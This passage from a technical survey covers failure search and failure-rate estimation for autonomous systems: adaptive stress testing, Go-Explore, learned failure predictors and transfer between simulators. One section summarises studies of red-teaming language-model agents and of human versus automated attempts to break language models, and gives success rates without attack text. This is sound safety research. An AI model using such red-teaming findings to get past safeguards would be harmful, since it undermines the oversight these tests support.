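They then raised the reward for failures that looked different from those the learner had already found. With the same number of iterations, the learner again found 25 failures. In 4, the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, in 6 the second car followed the first too closely, and the other 15 were of the original kind.

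In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, they added traffic rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formulas that define a safe distance and how each party must respond when the distance becomes too short. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, the safe distance is

$$v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v + \rho a)^2}{2b},$$

where $\rho$ is the car's response time, $a$ the most it may accelerate in that time, and $b$ the least it must brake afterwards. The changed reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run.

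Without the rules, the car was not to blame in the most common type of collision. With the rules, it had behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps.

The rules have parameters that someone has to set. With the values from this experiment, including a response time of zero, the safe distance at 11.1 metres per second is 9 metres. A response time of one second would make it 22 metres, and the car would be considered at fault in many more situations. Corso, Du and colleagues warn that these parameters affect which failures the method finds. The rules also exclude some failures by definition, because a collision in which the car obeyed every rule no longer counts as a failure.

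Experts can sometimes recognise danger without being able to write a formula for it. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), people labelled moments of simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe. A neural network learned to predict the labels, and its predictions became the learner's reward. When the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

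In one of two starting situations, the median share of improper responses in the failures found rose from 21% with the distance alone to 32% with the labels. This share measures how badly the car drove before it failed, so the increase does not show that the labels reduced the number of tests needed to find a failure.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried replacing the labels with the car's estimates of how good each action was. They counted a moment as critical if the best action was much better than the average one. This worked barely better than using distance. A car that follows another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, has only one good action, so the measure is high even though nothing is wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, all actions are about equally bad, so the measure is low.

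### Searching without the distance

If the tester removes the distance term, every run that ends without a failure receives the same final penalty, so the scores of these runs differ only by how likely their disturbances were. A run in which the pedestrian lunges forward and the car misses by centimetres then scores worse than one in which nothing unusual happens. The learner can therefore learn to avoid the disturbances that would cause a failure.

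Koren and Kochenderfer tried to solve this with Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete several tasks before earning any points. Go-Explore keeps a store of points that earlier runs have reached, grouped into "cells". It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a cell at random, favouring cells with a high estimated reward and cells that it has rarely visited.
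2. Return to that cell by replaying the disturbances that led there.
3. Continue from there with random disturbances.
4. Store any new cells. If the run reached a known cell by a shorter or better-scoring route, keep the new route.

Random search finds a failure only if a single run happens to include the whole sequence of disturbances that causes it. Go-Explore can replay part of a sequence and continue searching from there. Replaying works only if the same disturbances always produce the same run, so the method suits a simulator better than a physical robot.

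In a second phase, a neural network trains from the last step of a failure the search has found, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start. This can turn the failure into a more likely one.

The car approached the crossing at 25 miles per hour in all three test scenarios. Each method ran for 100 iterations with the same batch size.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the reward | Yes | No | No |
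| Pedestrian's start, from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Likeliest failures | No failures | No failures |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Found failures | Likeliest failures | No failures |
| Go-Explore | Least likely failures | Found failures | Found failures |

The hard scenario is the best evidence for Go-Explore, since it differs from the medium one only in the number and length of its time steps. The easy and medium scenarios are harder to compare, because both the reward and the pedestrian's starting point changed. In the easy scenario, average disturbances are enough to cause a collision, so deep reinforcement learning may have failed in the medium scenario partly because collisions were harder to cause, and not only because the reward left out the distance.

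Koren and Kochenderfer did not compare the methods with random testing, so the results don't show how many tests Go-Explore saves. The second phase improved every failure they applied it to, but it used ten times the batch size of the original search.

Some expert knowledge remained. In the video game, Go-Explore groups points into cells using a simplified description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a method that works without access to the simulator's state, so they grouped points by time step and the latest disturbance, rounded. Two runs share a cell at step 20 if the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors are similar at that step, even if the pedestrian is at the kerb in one and in front of the car in the other.

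This grouping requires no knowledge of traffic, but someone still had to choose how coarsely to round. People also chose the six disturbances, the model of how likely they were and the definition of a failure.

### Whether guidance hides unexpected failures

Lipkis and Agogino object to testers steering a search by hand towards the failures they expect. Steering finds more failures, but it may miss the ones nobody thought of, which may be the most serious in a safety-critical system. It also makes the test less independent, because testers who share the designers' assumptions about where the system is weak are unlikely to expose a mistake in those assumptions.

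The 25 identical failures at the crossing are weak evidence for this objection, because the repetition would remain without the distance term. Lipkis and Agogino explain that adaptive stress testing tends to return minor variations of a single failure because it looks for the most likely one. In the crossing experiment, the researchers got more variety by adding to the reward, which suggests that further guidance can sometimes widen a search.

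The main reply to the objection is that an unguided search may find no failures within the budget. In an extreme example from Lipkis and Agogino, a simulated aircraft drifts in gusty wind as it lands. The true probability that it lands too far from the centre line is about $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, so random testing would take more than a trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure.

A reinforcement learner trained on 25,000 landings guided the choice of wind in 10 million more. Correcting for this choice gave an estimated failure probability of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. The estimate is rough, but random testing with the same number of landings would almost certainly have produced no failures. The example is deliberately simple, since the aircraft does nothing to correct its course.

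Lipkis and Agogino present this method as more independent than a search led by experts. Yet its reward includes a term for moving closer to failure, which again requires someone to define the distance. They also applied the approach to a real collision-avoidance system for small drones, and their presentation slides report that the learner caused a near-collision in 97% of runs. (That is the success rate of a search designed to cause near-collisions, so it gives no indication of how often they happen in ordinary flight.)

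A tester can also divide the test budget. In the humanoid example, the engineer could run half the tests on the suspicious poses and half on random ones. If the suspicion is right, the first fall takes about 2,200 tests on average instead of 1,100. If it is wrong, the first fall takes about 220,000, whereas testing only the suspicious poses would never produce one.

For the humanoid, this precaution sacrifices little. It doesn't help with the landing aircraft, because the random half of the budget would find no failures. A search that uses less expert knowledge, such as Go-Explore, may be a better use of that half, but the crossing experiment is too small to show how well it would work on harder problems.

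### Listing failure modes for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a mailbox and sending emails. People who test these agents often start from a list of failure categories, which helps them spread their effort over different kinds of failure. But a broad category can make coverage look better than it is.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) sorts 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and also into more specific groups based on descriptions drawn from the failures themselves. The category for incomplete work contains 264 failures, which belong to 163 specific groups. The largest specific group has only 11 failures. A tester who found one failure in each category would have missed most of the specific groups.

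Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, audited three existing sets of safety tests for agents. They first had a language model list possible failures. For each environment, such as email or travel booking, the model received the available tools and proposed 25 sequences of tool calls that a user might need. It identified a point in each sequence where something could go wrong, then turned each sequence into 20 concrete tests with different users and circumstances.

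In one example, a user asks the agent to forward confidential financial results to the "billing head". The contact search returns two people, an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the file to whichever is listed first. The request is harmless, and the failure comes from how the agent chooses the recipient.

Chen and colleagues converted the existing tests into safety rules to find out whether those tests already covered such failures. For each existing test, a language model wrote a rule that would prevent the failure. An algorithm picked a small set of rules that together prevented all of these failures, and people removed duplicates, which left between 7 and 20 rules per environment. The researchers then gave the agent these rules one after another and dropped each new test that the agent handled safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of the 500 new tests that remained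 at the end.

The ranges below are for four environments in each set of tests.

| Existing tests | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

The abstract gives the result as "more than 20%" uncovered, but only 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment exceed 20%, and none of those 19 are from AgentHarm. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5's rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27.8% to 46.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower rates partly to its ability to apply the rules to new cases. The uncovered rate therefore depends on the agent as well as on the gaps in the existing tests.

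The uncovered rate also depends on how the new tests were generated. The language model was instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate. The rate is a share of these selected tests, and nobody knows what share of all possible failures the existing tests miss. A second language model judged which runs were unsafe, with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. If it makes the same mistakes every time, they could account for much of an uncovered rate of 6% or 7%.

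Chen and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, using 500 tests for each. In the email environment with GPT-4o-mini, asking a language model for failures gave an uncovered rate of 31.8%, and working from a fixed list of risk categories gave 40.0%. Their method, which lists tool sequences, gave 56.4%, and it had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations. Some of its advantage may come from the instruction to avoid easily blocked patterns, which the prompt for the simplest method did not include.

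### Human testers

Human testers can try ideas that nobody has written into a list or a reward, and they can change their approach after a single reply, but they are expensive to train. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that organisations need to protect their testers' expertise and well-being, and that automation should complement human judgement. It also points out that the field has no standard measure of success for this work.

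*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) compared human and automated attacks on a public platform where 1,674 users tried to break language models in 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with full automation and 63.1% with a mixture of automated and manual work.

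When people did succeed by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 in automated sessions. They also averaged 8 attempts per session, compared with 472.5 in automated sessions, which matters if each test takes a lot of time or money.

The users chose their own methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of automation. People rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, which makes manual work look faster. More skilled or persistent users may also be more likely to automate, which would make automation look more successful. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the platform.

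## Training a model to predict failures

An engineer who has watched a robot fall hundreds of times learns which starting poses are risky. A statistical model can learn this from records of past runs, then rate the risk of thousands of untried poses with little computation. The tester still has to run the real system, but can concentrate on the poses with high risk ratings.

A *failure predictor* is a function $f(x)$ that estimates the probability of failure from the initial condition $x$. (The 2018 DeepMind paper abbreviates it to AVF.) The true probability is

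$$f_*(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(c(x, Z) = 1\big),$$

where $c$ is the binary outcome and $Z$ is the randomness that the tester can't see. If the humanoid falls one time in ten from a bad pose and never from any other, $f_*$ is 0.1 for bad poses and 0 for the rest. Its average over the test distribution is the failure rate $p$.

### Fitting the predictor to the system's own results

The direct way to get a predictor is to run the system on a sample of initial conditions and train a classifier on the outcomes. *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, a 2020 student project by Moss, applied this method to a small neural network that misread about 6.8% of handwritten digits. In each of ten rounds, Moss ran the network on 250 images and trained the classifier on the results, repeating every error ten times so that correct answers didn't dominate the training data.

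Of the images the finished classifier flagged, 24% were real errors, compared with 6.5% of images picked at random. But it flagged only 153 of the 677 errors in the full set of 10,000 images.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that also shows how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the situations already tested. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit one to pass/fail results. They convert each result to a large positive or negative number, fit the model, and use the logistic function to turn its predictions back into values between 0 and 1. Each round then adds three tests:

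1. One where the model is most uncertain.
2. One near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where $f$ is about 0.5.
3. One drawn from the region where the model predicts failure, favouring situations that are likely under the test distribution.

The first two rules also favour likely situations in the early rounds, and this preference fades over time.

Moss and colleagues compared the rules on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, allowing 90 tests each time. The estimated failure probability was off by 94% on average with the boundary rule alone, because that rule tends to trace the edge of one region and miss the other. The error was 4.4% with the uncertainty rule alone and 3.6% with all three rules. Combining the rules helped mainly by raising the share of tests that found failures to about 30%, from 4% with the uncertainty rule alone.

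The next experiment tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the camera images, and the tester chose the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 runs and estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. Random testing would have found about 6 failures in the same number of runs. The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so nobody can say how accurate the estimate is.

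One of the artificial problems, which imitates the shape of the runway detector's failure region, suggests why this can work with pass/fail results when the cross-entropy method and subset simulation can't. Random testing found no failures in about 250,000 runs, but when the tester spread tests evenly over the whole range of both variables, 34% of them failed. The failures took up a third of the space and were rare only because the test distribution almost never produced those conditions. A tester who is free to try unlikely conditions finds such failures quickly.

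Spreading tests evenly is practical with two variables but not with dozens. A Gaussian process also becomes slow to fit as results accumulate, because the time grows with the cube of their number. Fitting 300,000 results would take about 27 million times as long as fitting 999.

Camera images have far too many pixels to search this way. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) searches over descriptions of images instead. A language model picks one keyword from each of several categories, such as "fog" for the weather. Software turns the resulting description into an image and runs the system under test on that image. Each keyword also has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for keywords with related meanings. For each category, a Gaussian process uses these embeddings to learn which keywords tend to come with failures. In a fixed share of the steps, the keyword combination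 with the highest predicted risk replaces the language model's choice.

Martin and colleagues first tried this on a network that recognises coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They created weaknesses by leaving every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random combinations out of the training data. The search found the failures fastest when a colour was missing and did much worse with the random combinations. This fits the design, because a separate model for each category can learn that cyan is a problem, but not that the network fails on a green 4 while handling other green digits and other 4s well.

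The second system was AirTrack, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. Five categories, including cloud cover and season, gave 1,440 combinations. Replacing some of the choices with the help of the Gaussian processes exposed failures faster than replacing them at random. A person still had to choose the categories and keywords, and some of the failures may have come from flaws in the artificial images.

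### Where direct fitting runs out of failures

All of these systems failed often somewhere the tester could easily look. The humanoid falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 episodes, slightly more than its whole training, contain about

$$\frac{300{,}000}{110{,}000} \approx 2.7$$

falls. There is a 6.5% chance that they contain none. A classifier trained on these results would be almost perfectly accurate if it predicted that the robot never falls. Repeating each fall ten times in the training data wouldn't help much, since the classifier would still have seen only two or three dangerous poses.

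A tester would need about 63 million episodes to collect 571 falls, the number of failures found in the runway detector. That would take five years at the pace of the 2018 simulations.

The tester also cannot spread tests evenly over all possible poses. The rules allow only poses that the test distribution can produce, and the robot's body has 21 degrees of freedom. Even two settings for each would give about 2 million combinations.

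### Learning from weaker versions

The robot fell much more often while it was still learning to stand. The *continuation approach* of Uesato and colleagues trains the predictor on these earlier falls, on the assumption that weaker versions of a system fail more often but in related ways. It has four steps:

1. During training, log each episode's initial condition and outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much exploration noise the robot's actions contained. This noise consists of random changes that make the robot try new movements.
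2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the robot fails very frequently.
3. Train a classifier to predict the outcome from the initial condition, the training stage and the noise level.
4. To predict failures of the final robot, enter a new initial condition together with the final training stage and a noise level of zero.

The second step matters because a robot that can barely stand falls from easy poses as well as hard ones, so its falls contain little information about which poses are hard. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 episodes. They also tested a car in a racing simulator, where the initial condition is the shape of the track and a failure is hitting a wall, and kept the last 150,000 episodes.

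The noise provides a second source of weaker robots. Several copies of the humanoid trained in parallel with normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.4 across the copies. Even late in training, the noisier copies could therefore provide examples of falls that the copy without noise rarely produced. The classifier takes the training stage and the noise level as numbers between 0 and 1, so it can learn how the danger of a pose changes with each.

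The approach needs no extra runs of the robot, because the training episodes have already taken place.

For the car, the predictor also had to generalize to a different kind of track. The researchers had trained the car on sharper turns than it would meet in the test, which made it about 20 times less likely to crash. As a result, fewer than 20 of the training tracks could also have come from the test distribution, and the predictor learned almost entirely from harder tracks.

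### Two designs for the predictor

The car's predictor is an ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units. It takes the 12 numbers that describe the track, plus the training stage, and outputs a probability. Training took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor.

Falls were rarer for the humanoid, so Uesato and colleagues used a design that compares each new case directly with logged ones. A one-layer network first converts the pose, training stage and noise level into 16 numbers. The predictor then finds the 32 logged cases whose numbers are closest. If the distance to case $i$ is $d_i$, that case gets the weight $w_i = e^{-d_i^2/2}$, which is 1 for an identical case and near 0 for a distant one. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant cases the most weight.) The estimate is

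$$f = \frac{b + \sum_{i \in \text{falls}} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $b$ is a small positive number that the predictor also learns. It works as though the log contained one extra fall and one extra pass, each with weight $b$.

Suppose $b$ is 0.1. If all 32 neighbours are close, with weights of 0.9, and none fell, the estimate is 0.1/29, or about 0.3%. If one fell, the estimate rises to 3.4%. For a pose unlike anything in the log, whose neighbours all passed but have weights of only 0.001, the estimate is 0.1/0.232, or 43%.

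A pose far from all known data therefore gets an estimate near one half, which is very high for a robot that almost never falls. The tester will waste some runs on unusual but harmless poses. However, the predictor is less likely than an ordinary neural network to rate a pose as safe merely because the log contains nothing like it.

Training this predictor took 50 minutes according to the paper's appendix. The main text counts 70 minutes when it calculates the time saved.

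### Why the predictor can be wrong about the failure rate

A predictor trained mostly on weaker robots will probably overestimate how often the final one falls. Uesato and colleagues use a simplified model to show why this need not matter. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two factors,

$$f_*(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the version of the robot. The factor $g(x)$ describes how dangerous a pose is compared with other poses, and $h(\theta)$ describes how prone that version is to falling.

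As an invented example, take the final humanoid and a weaker version that falls once in 1,000 episodes. Each runs for 300,000 episodes.

| Pose | Share of test distribution | Chance of a fall, weaker version | Chance of a fall, final version | Falls, weaker version | Falls, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Awkward | 1% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,200 | 150 | 1.4 |
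| Bad | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 220 | 150 | 1.4 |

The weaker version produces 300 falls and the final version about 2.7. If a classifier needs a certain number of falls to reach a given accuracy, it learns $g$ about 110 times faster from the weaker version. From 300 falls, it can learn that bad poses are ten times as dangerous as awkward ones.

The value of $h$ for the final version remains hard to learn because that version rarely falls. But failure search is unaffected even if the predictor does not reflect the improvement at all and gives bad poses a 1 in 2 chance of a fall instead of 1 in 220. The search depends only on which poses get the highest estimates, and those are still the bad poses.

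Multiplying every estimate by 110 doesn't affect risk estimation either. The tester uses the predictor to decide how much more often to test one pose than another, and those proportions stay the same. The tester then estimates the failure rate by running the final robot and correcting for the choice of poses.

Errors in $g$ matter, and the split into two factors can't always hold. Suppose the final robot falls one time in ten from its worst poses. Under the split, a weaker version that fails 110 times as often overall would have to fall from those poses 11 times in ten, which is impossible. Part of its higher failure rate must therefore come from other poses, so the relative danger of the poses changes during training.

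Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the split is not exact in practice. A flexible classifier that takes the training stage as an input can learn some of these changes if it is trained on enough falls from each stage, but not failures that none of the weaker versions had.

### Later predictors built on training logs

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses the training log more simply. Its tool, Indago, trains a classifier on each episode's initial condition and outcome, leaving out the training stage and noise level. It then makes the changes to initial conditions that most raise the predicted chance of failure. Across a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method from the 2018 paper.

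Without the training stage, however, the classifier can't distinguish an old failure from a recent one. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated such records become by rerunning the final agent on 4,547 initial conditions from the parking log. The agent passed in 71 cases where it had failed during training, and failed in 20 where it had passed. The log recorded failures for 2.6% of the 4,547 conditions, or about 120, so roughly 60% of the recorded failures no longer occurred.

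Xu and colleagues also use the agent's observations, actions and rewards, which are logged at every step of an episode, in addition to the outcome. DreamTest trains a *world model* on these records, a neural network that predicts how an episode will continue. From a new initial condition, the model generates several imagined episodes without running the simulator. At each step, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. An episode's score is the sum of the products of these two probabilities over all steps, and the prediction is the average score across the imagined episodes.

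With the same number of simulator runs, the best searches based on DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best alternative on the parking task, 22% more on a humanoid and 79% more on a self-driving car. These counts exclude repeats of earlier failures.

The parking agent still failed in 1.4% of the cases the researchers reran. An agent that fails this often produces enough failures to fit a predictor directly, so the parking result is weak evidence about systems as reliable as the 2018 humanoid. The imagined agent also learns its behaviour from logged actions, some of which came from weaker versions.

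### Transfer between successive versions

A developer who tests every new version of a system can also reuse what earlier tests revealed. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, do this for tests in which a reinforcement learner picks a disturbance at every time step, as in adaptive stress testing. A predictor based only on the initial condition doesn't fit such tests. Their method transfers *action values*, which estimate how promising each disturbance is in the current state $s$. For a new system, it combines them as

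$$\hat{Q}(s) = w_0(s)\,\hat{Q}_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\hat{Q}_i(s),$$

where $\hat{Q}_1, \dots, \hat{Q}_k$ come from tests of earlier systems and the method learns $\hat{Q}_{\text{new}}$ from scratch. It also learns the weights, which add up to 1. If the earlier tests are misleading in some state, the method can shift weight to the new values there.

Corso and Kochenderfer tried two kinds of sequence. In the first, each system improved on the last, such as a car whose blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. For some versions of the car, transfer reduced the number of training steps more than tenfold. In a simple grid game, it halved the number for some versions.

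In the second kind, the systems were about equally good but behaved differently, for example because their blind spots faced different directions. In the grid game, this made the basic method slower than starting from scratch. A modified method that learns to translate the old states and action values to the new system needed up to 50% fewer steps than starting from scratch. Both results support training the 2018 predictor on earlier versions of the same agent instead of on unrelated agents that also fail.

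A simpler form of transfer retrained only the last layer of the previous network. In three of the four sets of tests, it did worse than a network trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

This kind of transfer still requires many runs of the new system, because each network trained for 3 million steps. The continuation approach can train its predictor before the final robot has ever fallen.

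### Transfer from a cheap simulator to an accurate one

A simplified simulator of the same system, which takes less compute to run, can also supply failures. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search for a collision between a car and a pedestrian in a simplified simulator. They then use the sequence of disturbances that caused it as a starting point in an accurate simulator. A reinforcement learner begins near the end of the sequence and works backwards, as in the second phase of Go-Explore. It can change the disturbances, so the original sequence needn't cause a collision in the accurate simulator.

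Some failures in a fast, simplified simulator occur only because of its simplifications. If the learner moves its starting point back five times in a row without finding a collision, the method discards the sequence. Since the learner starts near the end of the sequence, its first attempts are short, and ruling out many of these false failures takes little computation.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Accurate steps after transfer | Accurate steps from scratch |
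|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noise in the car's readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| A much simpler model of the car's sensors | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Transfer reduced the number of accurate steps in every case, to between 4.7% and 44.1% of the original. These percentages exclude the fast, less accurate steps. In the third case, transfer saves time overall only if an accurate step takes more than about four times as long as a fast one. Industrial simulators can be slow enough for transfer to save time. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that pace, 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

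The learner can also start with the neural network it trained in the less accurate simulator. This further reduced the number of steps needed in the accurate simulator, to as few as 2,750 in the third case, but some other trials found no failures. Koren and colleagues recommend trying this first and switching to a fresh network if it doesn't work. They also warn that a search biased towards failures from the less accurate simulator could miss those that occur only in the accurate one, and that a failure probability estimated from such a search might be far too low.

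### Predicting a robot's failures without any failure data

For a physical robot, even a few hundred failures may be too expensive to collect. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts how changes in the surroundings will affect a robot arm that picks up and places objects, without recording any failures under the changed conditions.

The method takes images from the robot's cameras under normal conditions and edits them with an image-generation model, for instance by adding a person near the table. The robot's own neural network converts each edited image into a list of numbers. If these numbers are too far from those of normal images, the method flags the image as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that it doesn't flag.

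The method needs one measurement, the robot's success rate under normal conditions, to set the distance beyond which it flags an image. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the tester sets this limit so that the method flags 35% of normal images.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real hardware, covering twelve changed conditions and two control networks. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one network and 0.19 for the other. The predictions correctly showed that changing the height of the table would lower the success rate more than having a person stand nearby. In the trials, the new table height reduced the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

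With errors of this size, the method can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. It is more useful for deciding where a robot needs more training. When the researchers collected new training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions, the robot's success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in those conditions and by a factor of 2 to 5 in conditions with no new data.

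## Using the predictor to find failures and estimate how often they occur

A tester needs to use the predictor differently to find failures than to estimate how often they occur. To find failures, the tester can test only the conditions most likely to cause them. But an estimate of the failure rate has to account for failures throughout the test distribution, so the tester needs to spread the tests more widely and then correct for oversampling dangerous conditions.

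### Testing the condition with the highest rating

If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would test the most dangerous initial condition repeatedly. The proof, which Uesato and colleagues leave to the reader, starts with the condition $x_*$ that has the highest failure probability, $f_*(x_*)$. Whichever conditions the tester picks, each test passes with probability at least $1 - f_*(x_*)$, so the chance that $k$ tests all pass is at least $(1 - f_*(x_*))^k$. Testing $x_*$ every time achieves this minimum, and the first failure then takes $1/f_*(x_*)$ tests on average.

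A real predictor makes mistakes, and the condition with the highest rating may be a harmless one that the predictor overrates. A tester who kept repeating that test might never see a failure. Finding the highest-rated condition among millions can also be hard. Uesato and colleagues therefore use a simpler procedure:

1. Draw $n$ initial conditions from the test distribution.
2. Rate them all with the predictor and pick the one with the highest rating.
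3. Run the system once from that condition.
4. If it passes, start again with $n$ new conditions.

Because every round starts from a new draw, a single condition that the predictor overrates is unlikely to waste many tests. The number $n$ controls how much the tester relies on the predictor. With $n = 1$ the procedure is random testing, and with a very large $n$ it nearly always tests the conditions the predictor ranks highest.

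Take the invented case in which one pose in 11,000 is bad and the robot falls from bad poses one time in ten. If the predictor ranks the bad poses first, the search performs as follows:

| $n$ | Chance that a draw includes a bad pose | Average tests until a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 115 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 17 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 |

### The search experiments of 2018

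Uesato and colleagues tried this search on five controllers for the simulated racing car, with $n = 1{,}000$, and five for the humanoid, with $n = 10{,}000$. They did not tune $n$, because a tester who has not yet found a failure has no results to tune it on.

They had deliberately made failures rare. At test time the car always took the action its network rated most likely, instead of choosing partly at random, which roughly halved its crashes. Training the humanoid partly on demonstrations from another robot cut its falls to about a quarter. From each humanoid's training run, they also tested the version that their predictor-based method had judged most reliable. If anything, this choice makes the predictor look less effective, because it favours versions in which guided tests found few falls.

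The table gives the average number of tests until the first failure, as the median of the five controllers with the range in brackets.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Reduction | 198 times (65–250) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

(The reductions are medians of five separate ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the medians.)

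Testing can continue past the first failure when measuring such averages. Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million random tests and 20,000 guided ones per controller and took the inverse of the fraction that failed. For the median humanoid, 5 million random tests contain about 45 falls, so the estimate of 110,000 tests per fall has a standard error of around 15%, which is small next to a factor of 3,100.

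The savings in time are smaller because the tester has to train the predictor first. Random testing took 2.7 hours on average to crash the median car. The guided search took 1.1 minutes after 5 minutes of training, which makes it 27 times faster overall. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, which makes it 61 times faster. The tester trains the predictor only once, so the speedup grows as the search finds more failures. At the same pace, finding ten falls would take 770 hours by random testing and about 130 minutes with the predictor, which is 355 times faster.

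Uesato and colleagues then varied $n$ to see how much it mattered:

| | A tenth of the original $n$ | Original $n$ | Ten times the original $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, median tests | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanoid, median tests | 173 | 33 | 11 |

Relying more on the predictor helped in both cases, so its highest ratings were accurate enough to follow. Even the worst setting for the humanoid needed over 600 times fewer tests than random testing. However, the experiment measured only how many tests it took to find a failure, and a very large $n$ could keep returning the same kind of failure.

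A larger $n$ also takes more computation. In the humanoid times above, a random test takes about 2.5 seconds and a guided one 11. If the difference is the time needed to rate 10,000 poses, rating 100,000 would take about 84 seconds. The 11 tests at that setting would then take 16 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the 33 tests at the smaller $n$. In this simulator, the larger $n$ would probably reduce the number of tests but increase the total time. For a physical robot with a human supervisor, running 22 fewer tests would easily be worth ten more minutes of computing.

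### Replaying old training failures

The 2018 comparison also includes the baseline that reruns old training failures. It starts with failures from the training copy with the least exploration noise, most recent first, then moves to noisier copies. A version that used only recency did slightly worse.

Replay takes only a few lines of code, and for the median humanoid it needed about 10,000 tests to produce a fall, 11 times fewer than random testing. But for one of the five humanoids, none of the replayed conditions caused a fall, so the search had to continue with random testing and took 220,000 tests on average. Random testing alone took at most 180,000 for any of the five, so the replayed conditions must have added at least 40,000 tests without producing a fall.

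Replay did not help with the car either, because the trained car did not crash on any of the few training tracks that could also have come from the test distribution.

Uesato and colleagues explain that a system may learn to handle the conditions it trained on but keep the underlying weakness. A humanoid could stay upright from every pose that once made it fall and still fall from similar ones. The predictor can rate those similar poses as dangerous, which is why it took 33 tests instead of 10,000 to find a fall using the same training log. A tester could still try replay first, with a limit on reruns.

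### Correcting for the choice of tests

The median humanoid falls in about one of every 33 guided tests, which is about 3,000 times its real failure rate. To estimate the real rate, the tester uses *importance sampling*, which tests some conditions more often than they occur and weights each result to correct for this.

Let $p_X(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ under the test distribution, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester picks it. Each result gets the weight $p_X(x)/q(x)$, as in the cross-entropy method. The estimate from $N$ tests is

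$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, c(X_t, Z_t).$$

On average it equals the true failure rate, because $q$ cancels:

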